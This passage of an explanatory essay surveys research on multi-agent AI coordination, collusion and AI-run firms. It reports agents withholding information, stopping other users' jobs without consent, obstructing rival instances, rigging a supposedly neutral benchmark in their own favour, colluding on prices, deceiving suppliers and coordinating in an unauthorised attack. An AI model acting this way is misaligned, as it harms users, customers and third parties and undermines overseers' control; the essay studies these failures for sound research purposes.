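| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Discussion, with another agent summarising each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a vote | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 93% | 98% |

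In the third arrangement, each agent had to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly at sharing them.

AIs may have an advantage over people here. If Faulmüller and colleagues are right, many human groups would fail even after a full exchange, whereas these agents almost always succeeded, although the tasks were different. An operator can also attach everything an agent has read to its first message, which nobody can do with a person. Asking agents to share is less effective. GPT-4.1 agents that Li and colleagues told to share everything were right only 47% of the time on the three tasks used for that test.

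Other remedies were less reliable. Telling one of four agents to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Adding members seemed to lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%, although the larger groups had different tasks.

It is unclear how much of the problem more capable models will solve. Li and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well it would do in a group. Anthropic found that its more capable models did better, with Mythos 5 far ahead. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one developer's models and from decisions with only two options.

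### What it costs to split the data

The agents in a hidden profile don't know that the others have different facts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, removed this difficulty by telling every agent that none of them had enough information to solve the task alone. They divided numbers or other data among 2 to 100 agents, who had to work out an exact answer together. They measured the loss from splitting the data as

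relative coordination cost = 1 − SR(k agents) / SR(one agent)

where SR is the success rate, the average share of agents that submit the correct answer. The single agent has all the data. On the hardest tasks, one agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time, while two agents with half the data each succeeded 41% of the time. The cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%.

| Type of task | Loss with two agents | Loss with fifty agents |
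|---|---|---|
| Combining a result from each agent, such as finding the largest number | 15% | 46% |
| Passing results between neighbours, such as keeping a running total | 31% | 80% |
| Reorganising all the data, such as sorting a whole list | 49% | 100% |

These figures are for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, two other open models from 2025, showed similar trends. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, but its teams averaged only 37% across all tasks and team sizes.

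The measure can mislead because the amount of data grew with the number of agents, and the single agent also did worse with more data. From fifty to a hundred agents, the teams' shortfall relative to the single agent on the middle type of task shrank from 80% to 62%, even though their success rate fell from 6% to 5%. The shortfall shrank because the single agent's success rate fell faster, from 30% to 13%.

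Liu and colleagues examined what went wrong. In 37% of the runs they analysed, agents submitted an answer too early. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of the others. In 30%, the agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data it needed but made a mistake in the calculation. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

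The last kind of mistake should matter less for agents that can run code, which these agents could not do. But a program would not stop an agent from answering before the data arrived, unless someone wrote the program to wait.

### When one source is lying

A group that shares everything also spreads false information. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout sometimes lied about things that affected the decision. Because the scouts' reports partly overlapped, its claims would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

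As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, but every model's accuracy depended on noticing contradictions, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would catch a liar whose claims nobody else could check.

An operator might respond by making agents more suspicious, so that they believe a claim only if a second source confirms it. This rule would block most of the scout's lies. But if the four managers followed it, they would throw out every point that only one of them knew, leaving Ben ahead by three to one. If they believed everything, they would correctly hire Anna, but a lying scout could easily fool them. Changing how suspicious the agents are can only reduce one kind of failure by increasing the other.

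Agents can do better if they distinguish claims that nobody else can confirm from claims that others contradict. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can be open to new facts without believing every lie.

Checking the evidence directly is safer still. In one experiment in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, some agents submitted faulty reports. A team that checked each report against rules for valid records before accepting it got every answer right, while models that reasoned repeatedly over the unchecked reports got every answer wrong. Such checks work for documents and calculations, but there may be nothing to check a witness's memory against.

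Counting how many agents make a claim is a poor substitute for checking it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that AI groups gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents, which is a mistake if those agents all read the same document. Favouring rare facts instead was no better as a general rule, because it helped only when those facts supported the right answer.

### Markets, courts and peer review

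Human institutions can draw out private knowledge while limiting the damage from lies. Anthropic argues that markets, courts and peer review do this by changing people's incentives rather than by making anyone a better judge of truth.

In a market, the only person who knows that a mining company has found gold can buy its shares. This pushes up the price, so his knowledge has an effect even if nobody would have believed him. A trader who acts on a false belief loses money. But a liar can still manipulate the market by buying shares, spreading a rumour and selling before the truth comes out.

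In court, each side has a reason to bring out facts that the other would rather leave out. Judges and juries can be more cautious about testimony from people with something to gain, but they can still give weight to a lone witness. Peer reviewers similarly have the job of looking for faults in an author's claims, and an editor can side with one critical reviewer against several favorable ones.

AI agents would need their own versions of these arrangements. Short-lived agents have little reputation to protect, but an operator could give them lasting identities and record which of their claims proved false. These records might be more complete than any that a human office keeps, but they would be of little use if an agent with a bad record could return under a new name.

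A method that helps groups of people won't necessarily help groups of AIs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a dissenting agent, whose role was rather like a critical reviewer's, helped one model and badly hurt another.

### One reader or many?

The operator of an AI system can give all the material to one reader, which human organisations often cannot do. If the files for a hiring decision came to 100,000 words, each member of a committee would need about seven hours to read them. Fable 5.2's context window could hold seven times that much text.

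In Anthropic's, Li's and Liu's experiments, one agent with all the facts did better than a group with the facts scattered among its members. The operator should therefore usually put all the material in one context if it fits comfortably and no rule forbids it. Other agents can still check the answer or work on separate questions.

Some archives are too large for this, and models can lose accuracy long before their context windows are full. In Liu's experiments, each agent had about 300 tokens of data on average, so the data for a hundred agents came to roughly 30,000 tokens, less than a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's window. A single agent running on that model succeeded at most 20% of the time with that much data, and teams of a hundred agents that divided the work did even worse.

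A compromise is to have many agents read and one decide. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* tested this with 16 clues that together identified one of twelve possible answers. Several agents copied their clues into a shared table, and a final agent chose the answer. The final answer was right 26% of the time when the table contained an average of 36% of the deciding clues, 96% of the time with 76% of them, and every time with all of them. A model with 8 billion parameters and a complete table was right 58 percentage points more often than a model with 70 billion parameters and no table.

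This arrangement depends on the readers knowing what to pass on. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a group has to choose an evacuation route. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so an agent summarising its own documents might leave out the river level. The deciding agent should therefore be able to question the readers, as the receiver did in Rossi and colleagues' experiment with saved internal states, although it would still have to think of asking about the river.

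Privacy can also prevent pooling. Two hospitals may not be allowed to combine their patients' records, and rival companies won't want to show each other their plans. Their agents could exchange only their conclusions, but in the hiring example all four managers would vote for Ben. Adding up the managers' scores would also favor Ben, twelve to eight, because each point that everyone knows counts four times. To correct the total, the agents have to identify the points they have in common without revealing them to each other. Secure hardware could compare the points and release only the final choice, if all the parties trusted it.

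## What happens when AI agents serve different users or conflicting instructions?

An agent booking a doctor's appointment for one patient competes for slots with agents booking for others, and a programmer's agent may need the same test machine as a colleague's. These agents can't all get what their users want. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models handle such situations better, even when an agent can help another without giving anything up.

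### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public list showed which agent held each piece. Agents could ask for any piece and send copies of their own without limit. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole group. An agent therefore lost nothing by sending a piece, and doing so helped the group.

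The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Agents ask in one round and submit in the next, so each can finish two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents can finish about 200 tasks, and a program that followed this policy finished 204.

To find out why groups of AI agents fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program asked for every missing piece, and the agents decided what to send. In another, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows each group's output as a share of the 204 tasks.

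| Model | Normal game | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. Its agents did almost perfectly when a program answered their requests, so they knew how to ask for information and submit tasks, but they did badly when they had to share information themselves. The o3 agents used language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 agents never wrote this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for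 it.

Unwillingness to share doesn't fully explain the agents' poor results. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and its notes rarely mentioned withholding, yet its output fell by two thirds when a program made the requests. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. In that automated version, o3 agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they had every piece, so part of their shortfall was unrelated to sharing.

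Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its group's output (r = 0.16). This is weak evidence that ability doesn't matter, because with only eight models the true correlation could be strongly positive or clearly negative. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

Doubling the group to 20 agents raises the possible total to 400 tasks. Most models scaled fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the maximum fell from 79% to 73% and Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%, while o3's hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 20 agents finishing no more tasks than ten. Yadav and colleagues describe a more general collapse, in which larger groups failed to submit tasks that were ready. But their figures for 20 agents equal each group's total divided by 400, a different measure from the one they used for ten agents.

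Simple remedies helped. Spelling out the best policy doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Paying senders $1,000 for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled o3's, from 34 tasks to 100. The payment didn't make the game easier to understand, so this result supports the view that o3 had been withholding information.

Nobody has reported how people would do in this game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with models in the prisoner's dilemma, where players do give up something by cooperating. People cooperated in 56% of their choices when they kept the same partner and 29% when partners changed. They had good reason to cooperate less with changing partners, who would not be around to return the favour. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, but the models adjusted less well when partners changed. Qwen always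 cooperated, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%.

More information can also make an agent less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see one past round, but only 25% when it could see 80. Gemma and Llama models almost always cooperated, however many rounds they saw.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

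Users who share a budget or a calendar could each use their own agent, or they could all use the same one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The separate agents could message each other, but in all four settings the group did worse with them than with one shared agent.

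The scores below are for Opus 5. The first two are shares of the best possible result, and the third is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | A leader who ranked jobs by value |
| Time to test software before a release | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
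| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions about booking |
| A food order or group booking | About twice as likely to respect a user's special request | | Making agents read their messages before ordering |

The computing budget was too small for all the users' jobs, but often nobody decided which to drop, and agents spent tokens on jobs that never finished. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every group size. With four or eight users, a team whose leader ranked jobs strictly by value even beat the single agent.

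GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, but the users whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

A leader doesn't always help. In the hardest of the software scenarios, adding a leader but no guidance cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most, without adding a leader, raised the score to 97%.

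At the clinic, every appointment was taken, so an agent could help an urgent patient only by moving a routine one. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. Unlike groups that fail at hidden profiles, Opus 5 agents that failed one of these patients had usually brought the facts together. In 80% of these failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the agents tended to book the patient for a later day instead of moving someone else. Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared patient notes. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised success to 95%. A single agent without those instructions reached 84%.

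Group orders went wrong mostly because of timing. If a user asked for only a side dish, for example, that user's agent almost always passed on the request, but in a third to a half of runs the agent placing the order had not yet received the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders, blocking each purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then respected the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. Letting only a leader place the order made hardly any difference.

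None of these experiments included people. Four human assistants would probably also do worse than one assistant serving all four users, because a single assistant sees every request and can decide which ones to leave unmet. The results are therefore evidence that AI agents do worse when authority is divided, but not that they handle it worse than people do.

AI makes it easier to avoid dividing authority, because one agent can read the requests of hundreds of users in seconds. Friends ordering dinner might share an agent, but companies bidding against each other would not. The companies' agents might also meet in settings where nobody has the authority to appoint a leader or set priorities.

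### Instructions that can't all be followed

Better planning can't satisfy everyone when users want incompatible things. In an Anthropic experiment, three instances of a model each tried to rewrite the same program in a different language, and only one could succeed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. With every model, the agents obstructed one another, and some runs ended only when two of the three gave up.

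Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, which makes the agents look more peaceful than they were. In many runs, one agent first won by force and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster, so a conflict may do a lot of damage before the truce.

Many truces were sensible. The agents repaired the damage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the conflict themselves by testing which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result, although no contract required them to. This ended the fight, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for and had no say in the decision.

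### Coordination at someone else's expense

Agents that serve rivals can also cooperate too well. Suppose five shops buy a product for 10 each, and 100 customers will pay up to 15 but always choose the cheapest shop. If every shop charges 15, they split the customers evenly and each makes a profit of 100. A shop that cuts its price to 14.90 takes all the customers and makes 490. The others then cut their prices too, and this continues until the price is barely above 10. Customers benefit from the price war, but the shops would all make more if they could agree to keep prices high.

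Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market like this and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. For the sellers, this was successful coordination between agents with competing interests, but it came at the customers' expense.

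The economists Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann report in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012) on a similar pricing experiment with groups of two to eight people. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, but larger groups mostly failed to keep prices high without it. Anthropic's agents may therefore be better than people at colluding without talking, although the two games differed in detail.

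The evidence from more realistic markets is less consistent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business, has them run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could be illegal but later moved towards it anyway. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its competitors. These agents formed cartels easily but, like many human businesses, had trouble maintaining them.

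Agents can also coordinate against their own developer's wishes. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents coordinated without permission in an attack on another company.

Anderson expects developers to face a difficult trade-off. An agent that readily follows a group is a good team member, but it may also follow a group that is doing something wrong. Training agents to resist manipulation protects their users, but can make the agents more stubborn and aggressive towards others.

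Agents may cooperate more easily with copies of themselves. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family than for other models. If two rival companies both use Opus, this could help their agents avoid needless conflict but also help them collude.

### Will more capable models do better?

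Mythos 5's truces are the best evidence that cooperation improves with ability, but other comparisons between models don't show a steady improvement. At the clinic, for example, when patients gave all their details in one call, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 85% for teams of the less capable Sonnet 5.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in safety. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to treat problems as someone else's responsibility. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. Putting one agent in charge of safety closed the gap.

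Collusion has risen and fallen from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in another of the company's business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and the newer Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three later models did not collude in the vending test, though all three deceived their suppliers. Training probably affects collusion more than ability does. Anthropic blamed an earlier model's cartels and lies partly on training it had used to prepare models for business.

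Many of the failures in shared work should be easy to fix, since a few sentences of instructions or a small software change removed most of them. Anthropic is right that they won't necessarily disappear on their own, but developers have strong commercial reasons to fix problems such as an agent ordering dinner before reading its messages.

Users have less reason to stop their agents from colluding when they benefit from it. A seller's agent that keeps prices high, for example, is doing what the seller wants. More capable agents could reach collusive agreements faster and hide them better. Conflicts between users will remain however capable the agents become, and someone will still have to decide whose interests take priority.

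## Would AI organisations outgrow human ones?

A hospital can treat far more illnesses than any one doctor. Firms, states and markets already do what no individual can, so an AI organisation has to be compared with them, not with one clever person.

However, groups don't keep improving as they grow. In most of the experiments AI Impacts collected, groups beat individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than people working alone, and when someone made a bad suggestion, it was usually another member who rejected it. But in a 1952 study of games like Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than groups of two.

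Real organisations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that traders had long known was a mistake. The traders couldn't correct the mistake themselves, so it continued. An AI organisation might therefore beat a large company without doing anything very clever.

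### Why one company doesn't do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying services on the market has costs beyond the price of the service. A restaurant owner could hire a different cook every evening, but she would have to find out who was free, compare prices and agree on the menu each time. An employment contract replaces these deals with one, in which the cook agrees to follow her instructions within certain limits, so she can decide later what she wants him to cook.

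Coase then asked why a single company doesn't produce everything. He argued that organising work inside a company becomes more expensive as the company grows, so a company will expand until doing one more job itself costs as much as buying it from someone else.

Much of this expense comes from human limits. A manager can keep track of only so many staff, so a growing company adds layers of managers, and each layer shortens what it passes up. If every manager passes on the most important fifth of what she hears, a chief executive four layers up receives 1/625 of the original. Employees also have their own interests, and someone hoping for a promotion may leave out bad news. To double its staff, a company has to find suitable people and wait for them to learn the work.

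Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that these limits are intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle build them without any wish to avoid work.

### A company made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develops this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including management, and assumes they can do basically anything a person can. He is only 25% sure his picture is roughly right.

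Such a company could copy its best engineer, with all her skills and judgement, as often as it could pay for the computing power. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that they are made of people, who can't be copied, so a corporation may struggle even to preserve its own culture as staff come and go. An AI company could duplicate a successful department and close the ones that failed.

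Patel uses Google as his example of management. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers and would share one view of what the company should do. A central system, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw and send out new, specialised copies. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this system, because a single good decision might be worth billions.

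The argument that AI organisations could copy staff is much stronger than the argument that they could combine what the copies learn. Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the AIs would exchange internal states directly. In experiments so far, copies have gained from exchanging internal states mainly when they left most of the material out, and merging the weights of separately trained models has usually brought only small improvements. Patel is describing much more advanced systems, so these results don't refute him, but nobody has shown how to do what he describes.

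The central system could instead read summaries, which Patel also suggests. Suppose 200,000 AI workers each wrote a daily report of 10,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, reading them all would cost $16,000 a day, which a company like Google could easily afford. But the reports would fill the model's context window 2,000 times. To fit into one window, each report would have to shrink to five tokens, or about four words. The company would therefore need intermediate systems to decide what mattered, much as human companies need middle managers. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the drawbacks of this arrangement, including details lost in compression, meanings that drift as they pass from agent to agent, and the work of checking. An AI company would still have an advantage, because its central system could go back to any full report in seconds.

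Patel himself mentions that having to put a thought into a few words forces the sender to work out what matters, so an AI company might choose to limit what its members send each other.

Even a perfectly coordinated company can be wrong about what people want, so Patel follows Branwen in arguing that its internal plans need an outside test, such as profit. Patel therefore doesn't think one company will inevitably take over the whole economy.

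He also expects a worse conflict between managers and shareholders. The AI running the company would know everything happening inside it, while shareholders would know about as little as they do now. If the AI proposed a $10 billion data centre, they would have no good way to tell whether the project served their interests. The company would have removed thousands of small conflicts between staff and managers, but its owners would depend entirely on the loyalty of one system.

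### How large could such a company grow?

Wei Dai made a similar argument six years earlier in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Large companies can spread fixed costs, such as the cost of designing an engine, over more sales. In human companies, the growing cost of coordination eventually cancels these savings. Dai argues that if all the workers were AIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of this cost would disappear and companies could grow much larger. Copies that faithfully served one person would be enough, without the AIs having to merge or write their goals as formulas.

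Dai also expects gains from combining monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of a scooter battery, which costs $200 to produce, and another is the only maker of the scooter. Nobody will pay $1,000 for the scooter, but each dollar off that price brings one more buyer. If there are no other costs, the battery maker earns the most by charging $600 for the battery, and the scooter maker then earns the most by charging $800 for the scooter. They sell 200 scooters and make a combined profit of $120,000. A merged company would earn the most by charging $600 for the scooter. It would sell 400 and make a profit of $160,000, so the owners and the buyers would both gain.

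In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that AIs with identical aims might still find their organisation's plan too big and complicated to understand. He had had this trouble at large companies whose aims he didn't disagree with. Wei Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses, with a chief executive who stepped in only where they could gain by working together. Its size would then be only a small disadvantage. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the bigger problem.

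In later experiments, agents with the same goal overwrote each other's files and duplicated each other's work, which strengthens Shah's original objection. Dai was also cautious about the prediction, noting that theoretical arguments had once led many intellectuals to expect central planning to outperform markets.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a model that separates these issues. It distinguishes *competence*, or how well workers do their tasks, from *coordination*, or how well they work with each other. In their main example, the company size that gives the highest output per worker is

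best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures the workers' average ability to coordinate. With c at 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c reaches 1, there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement near the threshold could have a huge effect on the size of companies.

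The formula for the best company size doesn't include competence. If every worker became twice as good at the job, a company of six would produce twice as much, but six would still be the best size. So in this model, smarter AI does not by itself lead to giant companies.

The same example shows why comparing an AI with one person can mislead. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, the model takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises weakness in either skill, so each person working alone has a competence of 1.8. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would have a competence of 3 and beat either person. But a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5 and it beats an equally large team of these AIs.

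Imas and colleagues conclude that today's AI is still well below the coordination threshold, above which a team ten times as large would achieve more than ten times as much. They base this on Toby Ord's estimate that such a team achieves only three to five times as much.

As Imas and colleagues point out, the estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. It also concerns agents working on a shared problem, while much of what companies do consists of separate problems. For example, twice as many agents can answer about twice as many customer emails. In such work, a giant company would have no coordination advantage over a hundred smaller ones, but it could still save on fixed costs.

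### Moving decisions to head office

A company can also become more centralised without growing. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines who should own and control a company's assets. In one example, a café chain has a head office and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance, so she and the head office bargain over the profits afterwards. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails. She therefore gets a larger share of the profits and has more reason to make the effort.

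The argument then has four steps:

1. Joint control of the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, for example because the cafés can share supplies. If she ran her café alone, her effort would be worth a fraction α of what it is worth when she works with the head office. Central ownership is better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, joint control has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.
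2. Suppose only the manager knows the local customers and she can't pass this knowledge on, as Hayek argued. The head office can't make use of the café without her, so owning it gives the head office no extra reason to invest, while she loses some of hers. Local ownership is now better.
3. AI learns what she knows from sales records and other data. The head office can then own both the café and the knowledge, so the condition in step 1 applies again.
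4. A head office with N cafés may be able to process information about only K of them. Central ownership is then better if λ is greater than (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, joint control has to make effort 12 times as valuable if the head office can follow ten cafés, but only 1.2 times if it can follow all of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They assume that managers can't make deals with each other without the head office, that joint control brings the same multiple however many cafés it covers, and that the head office makes good use of whatever it processes. The last assumption may be too generous to current AI, which can take in a long record of changes and still lose track of the present state.

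The case for local ownership in step 2 depends on the manager needing an incentive to make an effort, and an AI manager might not need one. A chain of AI cafés could therefore have a single owner even if local knowledge never left each café, with an AI instance there making the decisions. In that case, ownership would be more concentrated than decision-making.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that would keep decisions local. Some knowledge, especially about rare situations, may stay unrecorded. Sometimes there is no time to ask for instructions, as when a Mars rover would have to wait minutes for a signal from Earth. The law may require a licensed doctor or pilot to decide, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect limits on what AI can learn and process to matter less as it improves.

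Some early evidence that information technology helps organisations grow comes from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Information technology probably contributed, but chains also grew because they could buy in bulk, so the trend is weak evidence about what AI will do.

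### Would AI make companies smaller instead?

In a footnote, Coase observed that most inventions make it cheaper both to run a company and to use the market. If the telephone cut the cost of dealing with outsiders more than the cost of managing staff, companies would shrink.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. If agents can find suppliers, negotiate and enforce contracts cheaply, companies may outsource more of what they now do themselves. *Going Headless?* (2026) gives the example of companies that sell AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy a complete product because connecting separate parts was too much trouble, but an agent can now connect many of them.

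The effect probably depends on the work. Agents make it easier to find a supplier, but they don't remove the conflict of interest between buyer and seller. Copies working for one owner may have no such conflict. Markets should therefore gain most where a buyer can easily describe and check what she is buying, such as a thousand steel bolts, while companies should keep an advantage where the details can't be settled in advance, as with the restaurant's cook.

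### What would hold back a giant AI company?

Copying good AI workers gives a company no lasting lead if its rivals can rent the same model. Patel expects the advantage to shift to private data and other intellectual property. General Motors could run copies of AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but it wouldn't have the driving records that Tesla used to train its cars. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop a single company from taking over.

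Without rivals, a company would also find it harder to notice its own failures. Shah pointed out that if each division became the only supplier in its field, the company would have no replacement for a bad one. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division, which would show losses but not whether someone else could have done the job better.

A company of copies may also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose a bank has a thousand loan officers, each of whom has a 5% chance of badly misjudging a certain kind of business. If their mistakes are independent, about fifty officers will make bad loans and the bank can absorb the losses. If the officers are copies that share every misjudgement, there is a 95% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 5% chance that they all do. The average loss is the same in both cases, but with copies the bank has a 5% chance of losing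 twenty times that amount. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could also happen across companies if many use the same model. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

The law could limit AI companies more directly. Shah noted that competition law already stops monopolies from merging. Dai doubted that such laws would last if countries that allowed mergers grew faster, and suggested that some governments might put their whole economy under one AI.

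It is also unclear who would be responsible for what the agents did. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or company that answers for it, but courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. Another option is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are, with assets that a court could seize. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that one company may answer for work that another carried out. A company that owned all its agents would avoid this split, which is another reason to keep work in-house.

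### Companies that have reorganised around AI

So far, companies built around AI have been smaller than others. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, which found that such startups employed 25% fewer people than similar startups founded at the same time. They also had fewer layers of management, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) notes that the same study found these startups more focused on engineering.

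This fits the prediction that AI with strong task skills but weak coordination leads to smaller companies. But the study counts only employees, so a company with ten employees and a thousand agents would appear small. Imas and colleagues recommend counting both staff and rented computing power.

An experiment at Procter & Gamble shows that AI can reduce the number of people a project needs by doing some of what a colleague does. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), 791 professionals worked on real product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. The experiment didn't test whether many AIs can work together.

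Established ways of working may slow companies down more than the technology does. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Those told how other companies had reorganised around AI went on to find 44% more uses for it than the rest. Good ways of organising can therefore spread between human companies too, but each company has to adapt them to its own staff, whereas Patel's company could copy the staff as well.

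In a September 2026 interview that Imas and colleagues cite, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to the ability of single agents to work for a long time. He also said that agents trained together tend to fall back on working separately. A company could still profit from thousands of agents that work separately, but it would get cheap labour without the shared mind that Patel describes.

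## How much power over humans would these abilities bring?

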